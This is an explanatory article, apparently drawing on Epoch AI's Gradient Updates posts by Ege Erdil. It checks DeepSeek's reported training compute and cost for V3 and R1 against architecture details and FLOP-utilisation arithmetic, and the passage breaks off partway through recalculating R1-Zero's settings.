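# Epoch AI's estimates of the compute and cost of training DeepSeek-V3 and R1

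## The disputed cost and the design of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download and run. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that performed about as well as the leading closed models on the company's own tests. In the accompanying technical report, DeepSeek (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Many people found this hard to believe. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that such capability was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs"; DeepSeek had used 2,048. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a version of V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. Public interest rose sharply, and more people suspected that DeepSeek had under-reported or misrepresented its costs.

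Three days before R1 came out, Ege Erdil explained V3's design in *How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?*, a post for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In a second Epoch AI post about two weeks later, Erdil called the charge of under-reporting implausible and estimated that turning V3 into R1 had cost about another $1 million. Both posts belong to Gradient Updates, a series of commentary by individual authors. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the series does not necessarily represent the views of Epoch AI as a whole, so the judgements are Erdil's own.

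### Units and stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. They calculate the cost from GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

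Utilisation connects the two units. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's necessary computation, and researchers often abbreviate it to MFU, for model FLOP utilisation. For the rest of the time the chip waits for data or does overhead work. This gives

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per GPU per hour × utilisation)

and lets an outsider who knows the model's size, the amount of training text and the type of chip test whether a reported number of hours is plausible.

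Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. In the later reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model generates answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. V3 had a brief RL stage, and R1's reasoning ability comes from a much longer one. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only the final training run, which produced the released model, and not the whole cost of developing V3. The company explicitly excluded its earlier research and its ablations, which are experiments that train a model with and without a component to see what it contributes.

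### Multi-head latent attention

Erdil's first post singled out multi-head latent attention (MLA), several changes to the mixture-of-experts design, and multi-token prediction. Not all of these were new, since DeepSeek had already used MLA and its form of mixture of experts in V2, earlier in 2024, and it adapted multi-token prediction from other researchers' work. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports some scepticism about their novelty, but calls V3 extremely good for the FLOP spent on it.

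MLA changes how the model stores what it has already read. V3 is a transformer, a stack of layers, and has 61 of them. Inside each layer a token is a vector of 7,168 numbers. An attention block mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Attention runs in parallel heads. For every head the model multiplies the token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of the current token *t* with the key of each token *j* so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights:

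output(t) = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(q(t) · k(j) / √d) × v(j)

where *d* is the length of a key.

A model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so it stores them in a KV cache and reads them back at every step. V3 has 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Over 61 layers, that makes about 2 million numbers, or 4 megabytes per token at 16 bits (two bytes) per number. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest V3 accepts, would fill 512 gigabytes, while Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

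Reading the cache is also slow. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) calculate in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* that ordinary attention does about one FLOP for each byte it loads, while an H100 could do about 295 in the time it takes to load that byte, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

The common remedy is grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one key and one value. This shrinks the cache in proportion to the size of the groups. But heads in a group can then differ only in their queries, so the model is less able to pick up different kinds of information at once. Quality falls as the groups get larger.

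With MLA the heads keep distinct keys and values, but the model stores neither. It multiplies the token's vector *h* by a matrix that compresses it to 512 numbers, and stores this short vector *c*. Two further matrices expand *c* into keys and values for all 128 heads:

c = W(down) h,  k = W(up, keys) c,  v = W(up, values) c

A separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, records the token's position. The cache therefore holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, about one fifty-seventh of 32,768. At two bytes per number, the 61 layers together need 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers on V3's hardware, reports exactly the same figure. The text of 128,000 tokens now needs 9 gigabytes.

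The factor of 57 somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, since most large models used GQA by then. Compared with two GQA models, the saving is smaller but still large. Zhao and colleagues give 328 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, which are 4.7 and 7.3 times V3's figure.

Expanding every stored vector back into full keys at each step would lose much of the gain. The model avoids this by changing the order of multiplication. The match between a query and a key is q · (W c), which equals (Wᵀ q) · c, so the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. Transformers of this type mark position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's position. A rotation in the middle of the product would prevent the reordering, so the model keeps the position key separate.

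MLA saves memory but requires more arithmetic. Each head compares vectors of 576 numbers instead of 128, and averages vectors of 512 instead of 128. That raises the multiplications per head for each earlier token from 256 to 1,088, or 8.5 million across 128 heads and 61 layers. Since V3 otherwise does about 37 billion multiplications per token, attention accounts for half the work once the text reaches roughly 4,400 tokens. Erdil, in the second Epoch AI post, puts the crossover at around 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B, and describes V3 as limited by arithmetic on long texts where other models are limited by memory. That description may be slightly too strong. By the formula of Zadouri and colleagues, attention with V3's 128 heads does about 256 FLOP per byte, just under the 295 an H100 can manage. That would put the arithmetic and memory limits close to balance,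 though in either case MLA uses arithmetic capacity that other designs leave idle.

Whether MLA also makes for a better model is less certain. DeepSeek's V2 paper reported ablations in which GQA did worse than full attention and MLA did better, as Raschka, who writes about model architectures, recounts. Erdil took them to show significant gains for MLA but added that it was "unclear how much we can trust these results". There are good grounds for that caution:

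- Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025), in *TransMLA*, point out that DeepSeek never ran MLA and GQA against each other. The ranking rests on comparing each with full attention.
- The studies that established GQA found it about as good as full attention, Raschka notes, so the loss in DeepSeek's tests may not be general.
- It is odd for compressed keys to beat uncompressed ones. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, suspect that the separate position key produced the gain, and DeepSeek reported no ablation of it.

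Meng and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for MLA. Sharing a key among several heads gives the same result as repeating columns in the matrix that produces the keys. A matrix with repeated columns has low rank, so it factors into a compressing matrix and an expanding one, which is the form MLA takes. Any GQA layer therefore has an MLA equivalent with the same cache, but some MLA layers have no GQA equivalent, because MLA can give every head different keys. The proof ignores position encoding, and it concerns what a layer can represent, not what it will learn in training. When Meng and colleagues added the extra capacity to a Qwen model without their initialisation method, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by only 0.15 points.

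Independent experiments comparing MLA with GQA have had mixed results. Zadouri and colleagues trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters and measured perplexity, a score of prediction error where lower is better, at 10.25 for MLA and 10.20 for GQA. In a speech-translation test with similar memory use, *Multi-head Temporal Latent Attention* (2025) found MLA faster and more accurate than GQA. The memory saving follows from arithmetic and is undisputed, but any gain in quality looks small. Developers have still kept working with MLA, and *MLAfication* (2026) is an attempt to bring it to current models that use other kinds of attention.

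### Mixture of experts

A dense model puts every token through all its parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward block with 257 small ones, called experts, and each token passes through nine of them. One is a shared expert that handles every token, and a router picks the other eight from the 256 routed experts. Each routed expert has a learned vector, which the router multiplies with the token's vector to get a score between 0 and 1. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted in proportion to their scores.

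This is how V3 can have 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, the parameters it uses for any one token. Erdil checked the total against the configuration file that comes with the published weights. An expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, so the routed experts hold

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 = 653 billion parameters

The routed experts account for 653.9 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. That leaves about 17 billion for attention, the shared experts, the first three layers and the vocabulary, which is plausible. For the active parameters, nine experts in each of 58 layers make 23 billion, and the other parts that every token uses bring the total to about 37 billion. These calculations confirm the size of the model, which is needed for any estimate of the training compute, but not how much text DeepSeek used or how long the training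 took.

Training compute depends mostly on the number of active parameters. Zhao and colleagues put it at 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as V3. But all 671 billion of V3's parameters have to be in memory, whichever experts the router picks. DeepSeek's recommended set-up for generating text uses at least 320 GPUs, which the company lists as a limitation for small teams.

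Mixture-of-experts models are prone to routing collapse. An expert that the router favours early on gets more training, improves, and attracts still more tokens, while others learn hardly anything. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the experts sit on different GPUs and the rest must wait for the busiest one. Developers usually address this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the training objective. But the penalty pulls training away from predicting text, and a large one makes the model worse.

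DeepSeek gave each routed expert an adjustable bias instead. The router adds this bias to the expert's score only when choosing the top eight. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones by a small fixed amount (0.001 for most of the run). An expert with a score of 0.60 and a bias of 0.03 is chosen over one with a score of 0.62 and no bias, but its output still gets a weight based on 0.60. The shared expert is not routed and has no bias. It can hold knowledge useful for every kind of text, so the routed experts do not each have to learn it.

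DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models. In the larger, with 229 billion parameters, the score rose from 70.7 to 74.5 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems and from 40.2 to 46.3 on a programming test, but fell from 68.3 to 67.2 on a broad knowledge test. A further experiment suggests that the benefit comes from letting experts specialise rather than from the biases themselves. The older penalty enforced balance within each sequence of text, so the model had to spread even a page of pure code over all the experts. When DeepSeek applied a penalty across the whole batch of sequences instead, a model with 1 billion parameters reached a validation loss of 2.253, the same as with the biases, compared with 2.258 for the older penalty. V3 also kept a very small sequence-level penalty as a safeguard, so the method is not entirely "auxiliary-loss-free", as DeepSeek calls it.

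### Multi-token prediction

Language models normally learn to predict only the next token at each position. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the one after that as well, using an extra transformer block attached to the end of the model. The block takes the main model's final vector for a position, joins it to the vector for the actual next token, and predicts the token after it. Its errors count towards the training objective with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. This is meant to get more training signal from each piece of text, and perhaps to make the model prepare for later tokens.

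In DeepSeek's ablations, the technique improved results on most tests, but unevenly. With the same training data, it raised a 229-billion-parameter model's score from 44.5 to 53.7 on the programming test and from 72.3 to 74.0 on the mathematics problems, but lowered it from 67.5 to 66.6 on the knowledge test. The model's plain text prediction hardly changed. Wang and Kantarcioglu object that DeepSeek did not report the extra training time. It should be modest, since the technique adds one layer to the existing 61 and a second pass through the output layer, but without the figure nobody can calculate how much compute the technique saves for a given quality.

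After training, a user can discard the block or use it to speed up generation through speculative decoding. The block predicts the second token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction in the same pass that produces its own next token. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90 per cent of the predictions were right, so each pass yields nearly 1.9 tokens on average. The measured speed was 1.8 times normal. Zhao and colleagues add that speculative decoding slightly lowers throughput, the total output of the hardware across all users. The faster answers are therefore not necessarily cheaper.

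### Savings in training and savings in use

In its year-end review, Epoch AI credited the three techniques together with letting DeepSeek release the best open pre-trained model of the time with a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3. Only the mixture of experts directly cuts the FLOP per token, so it matters most to the dispute over the $5.6 million figure. Multi-token prediction adds a little computation to try to improve the model. Pre-training processes whole sequences at once and keeps no KV cache, so MLA reduces pre-training compute only through any improvement in model quality.

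The division between training and inference is less clear for R1, because in an RL stage the model generates its own training material, often thousands of tokens per answer. Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck in this stage. A design that lowers the cost of running V3 therefore also lowers the cost of turning it into a reasoning model.

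## Checking the V3 figure by arithmetic

In the V3 technical report, DeepSeek breaks the $5.576 million down by stage:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training on longer texts, which raised the length V3 can handle to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. Post-training is fine-tuning on example answers and the brief RL stage. The 5,000 hours for post-training look low partly because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the table does not include that model's training.

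Pre-training accounts for 96 per cent of the GPU-hours, so it is the part worth checking. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 55 days and 2,664,000 GPU-hours, exactly the total DeepSeek reports for pre-training. The exact match suggests that the company multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens rather than adding up logged hours. It may have had little lost time to include, since it says it never had to roll back the run.

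### Erdil's estimate

Training a transformer takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters to reduce the error, takes 4 FLOP per parameter. It uses a multiplication and an addition to find the parameter's effect on the error, and another of each to carry the error back to the previous layer.

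In the Epoch AI post on R1, Erdil applied this rule to V3's 37 billion active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Erdil rounded this to 3 × 10²⁴ and compared it with what the chips could have done. DeepSeek carried out most of V3's multiplications in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16 and doubles the chip's peak speed. Erdil assumed that the H800s were of the PCIe type, a plug-in card with an 8-bit peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over the reported hours, such chips could do at most

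2,664,000 × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Dividing the first number by the second gives a utilisation of about 23 per cent. If DeepSeek had trained on this much text but hidden most of the hours, the percentage would be suspiciously high. Erdil called the 23 per cent figure unspectacular and concluded that the reported costs were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

The result depends on the type of chip. Nvidia also makes an SXM version, which sits directly on the server's board and runs faster. For the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H800, Nvidia lists 8-bit peaks of 3,026 trillion FLOP per second for PCIe and 3,958 trillion for SXM. Those peaks apply only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, which the chip can skip. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* notes that the values for ordinary training are half as large, which gives 1,513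 trillion for PCIe and 1,979 trillion for SXM.

DeepSeek's chips were in fact SXM, according to the later hardware paper by Zhao and colleagues. Their higher peak throughput lowers Erdil's utilisation estimate from 23 per cent to 17. This strengthens the argument, because it means DeepSeek reported even more hours than the arithmetic required.

### DeepSeek's measured utilisation

Zhao and colleagues also published a utilisation figure for V3, which at first seems to contradict Erdil's. They give 38.94 per cent when counting only attention's comparisons with earlier tokens, which are the ones the model needs, and 43.73 per cent when counting all comparisons between tokens.

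Most of the difference comes from the choice of peak throughput. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion FLOP per second on each GPU and divided by the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. Dividing instead by the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion gives 19.5 per cent.

That still leaves a small gap between 19.5 and 17 per cent, which comes from the FLOP count. Erdil's rule makes 222 billion FLOP per token, while Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion. The rule of 6 covers only multiplications by parameters, but in attention the model also multiplies queries by keys, and values by their weights. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, each token has about 2,048 earlier ones on average. V3's keys have 192 numbers, including the part for position, and its values have 128. Across 128 heads and 61 layers, the extra work per token is

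3 × 2 × (192 + 128) × 128 × 61 × 2,048 ≈ 31 billion FLOP

where the 2 stands for a multiplication and an addition, and the 3 covers the forward pass and a backward pass of twice its size. This is about enough to explain the gap. It also raises the estimate for the whole of pre-training from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| FLOP per token | Peak speed assumed | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (Erdil) | PCIe, 8-bit | 23% |
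| 222 billion (Erdil) | SXM, 8-bit | 17% |
| 250 billion (Zhao and colleagues) | SXM, 8-bit | 19.5% |
| 250 billion (Zhao and colleagues) | SXM, 16-bit | 39% |

DeepSeek kept attention and a few other operations in higher precision, so neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak is quite right for V3. If attention runs at the 16-bit speed and everything else at the 8-bit speed, utilisation is about 22 per cent. Erdil's figure was therefore close, though partly by luck, because the slower chip raised it while leaving out attention lowered it.

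For a comparison with other companies, a later Epoch AI study, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), assumed 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training on H800s. Only one model in its sample was known to use 8-bit training, so the fairest figure to compare for V3 is 39 per cent. That is good but believable, since it is only a little above the study's range, as expected for a run that did most of its work in the faster 8-bit format.

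Erdil's agreement with Zhao and colleagues shows only that DeepSeek's account is consistent. The speed in the hardware paper, 272.8 billion tokens a day, implies 54 days for the full run, which matches the technical report, but both documents come from DeepSeek.

The check would also miss some misreporting. Utilisation is a ratio, so if DeepSeek had really used twice the text and twice the hours, the percentage would be the same. The published weights confirm the model's size, but only DeepSeek's own report supports the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens. Erdil accepted that figure as reasonable and in line with other models of this scale.

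Some outside evidence is consistent with DeepSeek's account of its hardware. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* traced numerical patterns in published weights to the chips that had probably produced them. Earlier DeepSeek models matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H800. This evidence doesn't show the number of chips or hours used.

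The arithmetic sets a lower limit on the GPU hours needed for a run of the stated size. An SXM H800 running constantly at full speed would take about 520,000 hours to perform 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek reported five times that many.

### Why the run was so expensive

About four-fifths of the chips' 8-bit capacity went unused, which is why Erdil thought the real mystery was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive". Erdil's explanation starts with the traffic that a mixture-of-experts model creates between GPUs.

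DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines. Before a token can pass through its eight experts, the system has to send its vector of 7,168 numbers to the GPUs that hold them. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, the total for the run is

2 bytes × 8 experts × 7,168 × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

Erdil made the pessimistic assumption that all of this travels over InfiniBand, the network between machines, at 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU:

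10²⁰ bytes ÷ (2,048 × 50 billion bytes per second) ≈ 11 days 7 hours

That covers only the trip to the experts in the forward pass. The results have to come back, and the backward pass repeats both trips. Four trips of equal size would take 45 days. Erdil allowed more for the return trip and thought that communication alone could easily take longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek describes a problem of similar size, with communication taking about as long as computation.

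The company's main remedy was to run communication and computation at the same time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs one batch of text on its forward pass with another on its backward pass, so the network moves data for one while the chips compute for the other. DeepSeek says this can completely hide the communication between experts. However, up to 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each GPU handle communication and are not available for the model's arithmetic.

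DeepSeek also reduced the amount of traffic. Each machine holds 32 of a layer's routed experts, and the router may choose a token's eight experts from at most four machines. The system sends the token's vector once to each of those machines, then passes it to the right GPUs over NVLink. NVLink connects the GPUs inside a machine and is about three times as fast as InfiniBand. Each vector therefore makes at most four trips between machines instead of eight. DeepSeek also sends the vectors to the experts at 8 bits per number, half what Erdil assumed, although the results return at 16 bits.

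With Erdil's other assumptions unchanged, these two changes reduce the outward trip from 11 days to just under 3, and the whole forward pass from about 23 days to 8.5. DeepSeek has since dropped the four-machine limit. In V4, its 2026 model, the router can choose experts on any machine (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

If the overlap works as well as DeepSeek says, communication cannot be the whole reason for the low utilisation. Zhao and colleagues break down a training step of 19.9 seconds, and the chips spent only 2.1 seconds of it waiting for other stages of the pipeline. Even with the reserved processor blocks added, most of the shortfall remains. Other causes include:

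- The H800 adds up 8-bit products with limited precision. DeepSeek's software therefore moves partial sums to more precise units after every 128 elements, and this movement costs time.
- To save memory, the system discards some intermediate results and calculates them again in the backward pass. Utilisation does not count the repeated work.

DeepSeek has not published enough for anyone to tell how much each of these matters. Erdil's calculation shows why a model like V3 is hard to train efficiently, but it does not by itself explain the 23 per cent.

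### Costs outside the final run

The check shows that the run is physically plausible at the stated price, but it cannot establish what DeepSeek spent. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. The exact price makes a limited difference, though. Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, at which V3's hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

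The earlier research and ablations that DeepSeek excluded from its figure matter far more. Its test of 8-bit training gives an idea of their scale. DeepSeek trained models of two sizes for about a trillion tokens, the larger one similar to V2, and compared them with 16-bit versions. Zhao and colleagues put V2 at 155 billion FLOP per token. At V3's efficiency, one run of the larger model would take around 110,000 GPU-hours and cost $220,000, and the 16-bit run would cost at least as much again. This one test would therefore cost about 8 per cent of the published total.

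Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's total resources. They called the widely quoted $6 million "wrong" as a cost for the model because it covers only GPU time for the pre-training run. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were "confident" that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

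These figures are uncertain because they come from SemiAnalysis's own model of AI chip supply, and the article states many of them as beliefs without showing the calculation. DeepSeek shares the GPUs with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which also uses them for trading. It is also unclear how the $500 million relates to the $1.6 billion.

The estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's because it covers buying a fleet of computers, while DeepSeek's covers using 2,048 of them for two months. At SemiAnalysis's average of $32,000 per GPU, the chips and servers used to train V3 would have cost about $65 million to buy, and they remained available for other work afterwards.

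Companies that have had to disclose their finances provide better evidence on the share of spending that goes to final runs. Denain and Wu took two Chinese developers' spending on research and development compute from the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. The developers were MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final runs with a calculation like Erdil's, converting FLOP to GPU-hours and then to dollars. They also included Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

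| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The error bars are wide. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's total covers only the computing it bought from outside providers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. These percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

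DeepSeek is not in the sample, and three companies are too few to establish a general rate. As an illustration only, if V3's $5.576 million were between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of spending on the research compute behind it, the total would be $25 million to $58 million. That would be several times the published figure but small compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. It would also exclude salaries, which neither DeepSeek's table nor Erdil's estimate covers.

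DeepSeek has not published comparable GPU-hour or cost figures for V4, which it released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger version, which is enough to estimate about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Sources cited in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) say DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing, so it may still disclose more. Denain and Wu took their spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai from listing documents.

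## Estimating the cost of R1's reinforcement learning

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025, but its paper described the training method. In the Epoch AI post on R1, Erdil used that description to estimate how much computation the RL stage had needed. DeepSeek published the GPU-hours in *Nature* in September 2025. Checking the R1 estimate against them is a harder test than checking the V3 one, because Erdil had no reported total for R1 to work from.

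### How the training loop works

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a version of V3 that learned to reason through RL alone, and then used what it had learned to make R1. For both it used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), its earlier paper on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a batch of questions whose answers a program can check.
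2. The model writes a group of answers to each question. Each complete answer, reasoning included, is called a rollout.
3. The program scores every answer. For mathematics it compares the final result with the correct one, and for code it runs a set of tests. An answer also earns reward for putting its reasoning inside the required markers.
4. The system normalises the scores within each group, to show how much better or worse an answer is than the others to the same question.
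5. Training adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The normalised score, called the advantage, is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

where r(i) is the score of answer *i*. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason why Erdil stressed the quality of V3: a model that never gets a hard question right gives RL nothing to reinforce.

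In the fifth step, the model maximises

average over *i* of min(ρ(i) A(i), clip(ρ(i), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A(i)) − β × KL

Here ρ(i) is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 based on a single batch. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalized.

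GRPO is cheaper than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the more common method. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward from a partial answer. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this loop raised V3's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

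### Erdil's formula and inputs

The cost of the loop depends on how many tokens the model generates and how much arithmetic each one takes:

FLOP = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

| Input | Erdil's value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | Graphs in the R1 paper |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | Borrowed from *DeepSeekMath* |
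| Answers per question | 64 | Borrowed from *DeepSeekMath* |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | Read off a graph in the R1 paper |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | Known from V3 |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 8 | Erdil's derivation |

Erdil also assumed, following *DeepSeekMath*, that the model is updated once for each batch of answers. Each further update on the same answers would take another 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

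The 8 is the sum of 4 for writing the answer and 4 for the backward pass. Writing a token normally takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, but with MLA, attention over 4,000 earlier tokens adds nearly as much again, so Erdil doubled the 2 to 4. In the backward pass, the system handles the whole answer at once, so it can expand MLA's compressed vectors into ordinary keys and values, and the extra attention arithmetic is small enough to ignore.

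This estimate has errors in both directions. While writing a 4,000-token answer, the model attends to only about 2,000 earlier tokens on average, so the 4 is too high unless lengths vary so much that very long answers dominate. In the other direction, Erdil assumed that training could reuse the forward pass from generation, but DeepSeek's software runs the finished answers through the reference model and then through the model being trained, which adds about 2 FLOP each time. A total of 12 is probably closer than 8.

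Erdil's inputs give

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

which the post gives as 6.1 × 10²³. At the 23 per cent utilisation that Erdil had calculated for pre-training, this takes about 490,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $1 million at $2 an hour.

### The cross-checks and the final figure

The RL stage would have cost as much as pre-training only if its utilisation had been about 5 per cent. Erdil thought that unrealistic and tested it in two ways.

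One was generation speed. A model writes the tokens of an answer one after another, so 8,000 rounds of 4,000 tokens make 32 million tokens in sequence. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second, and at that speed the sequence takes seven to eight days. That was short enough that DeepSeek didn't need faster generation. 2,048 GPUs would need roughly the same time to do the arithmetic at the utilisation achieved in pre-training.

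Erdil also used DeepSeek's prices to estimate the cost. DeepSeek originally charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3. Two trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million at that price, which Erdil took as an upper limit on the cost of generating them. At the discounted price of $0.30, they would cost $600,000, and adding the backward pass brings this close to $1 million.

The estimate so far covers only R1-Zero, which reasons well but mixes languages and produces output that is hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the original V3 base model on a few thousand readable examples and ran RL again. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 training examples, fine-tuned the base model on those, and finished with another RL stage. Erdil put the 800,000 examples at 6.4 billion tokens, which DeepSeek used twice, and treated the cost of fine-tuning on them as negligible.

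The second round of RL was harder to estimate. If it cost as much as the first, the total would double to $2 million. But Erdil thought DeepSeek might well have used 512 questions per step, which would halve the estimate. Because one unknown could raise the figure and the other could lower it, Erdil kept $1 million and expected to be "about equally likely to be wrong in either direction".

### The published cost

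DeepSeek's cost breakdown is in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls it the first disclosure of R1's training cost.

| Part | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
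| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, a quarter of the number used for V3, and R1 took about another 80 hours on the same chips. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they leave out the preparatory experiments it ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

Erdil's $1 million estimate was therefore about 3.4 times too high. That error is reasonable for an estimate based partly on another model's settings, and Erdil was right that RL had cost far less than pre-training. The formula describes only R1-Zero, and for that model alone the estimate was 4.9 times too high.

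The FLOP estimate was much further off. At the peak speed Erdil assumed for an H800, 101,000 GPU-hours yield

101,000 × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

even if the chips never pause. That is less than the 6.1 × 10²³ Erdil thought the run had needed. With the higher peak of the SXM chips that DeepSeek actually used, the limit rises to 7.2 × 10²³, and Erdil's figure would imply 85 per cent utilisation. DeepSeek managed less than a quarter of that in pre-training, which is much easier to run efficiently.

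### Recalculating with R1-Zero's real settings

The revised R1 paper gives the settings Erdil had to guess. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Each step therefore produced 512 answers, not the 65,536 that Erdil had assumed, and the whole run produced 5.3 million.

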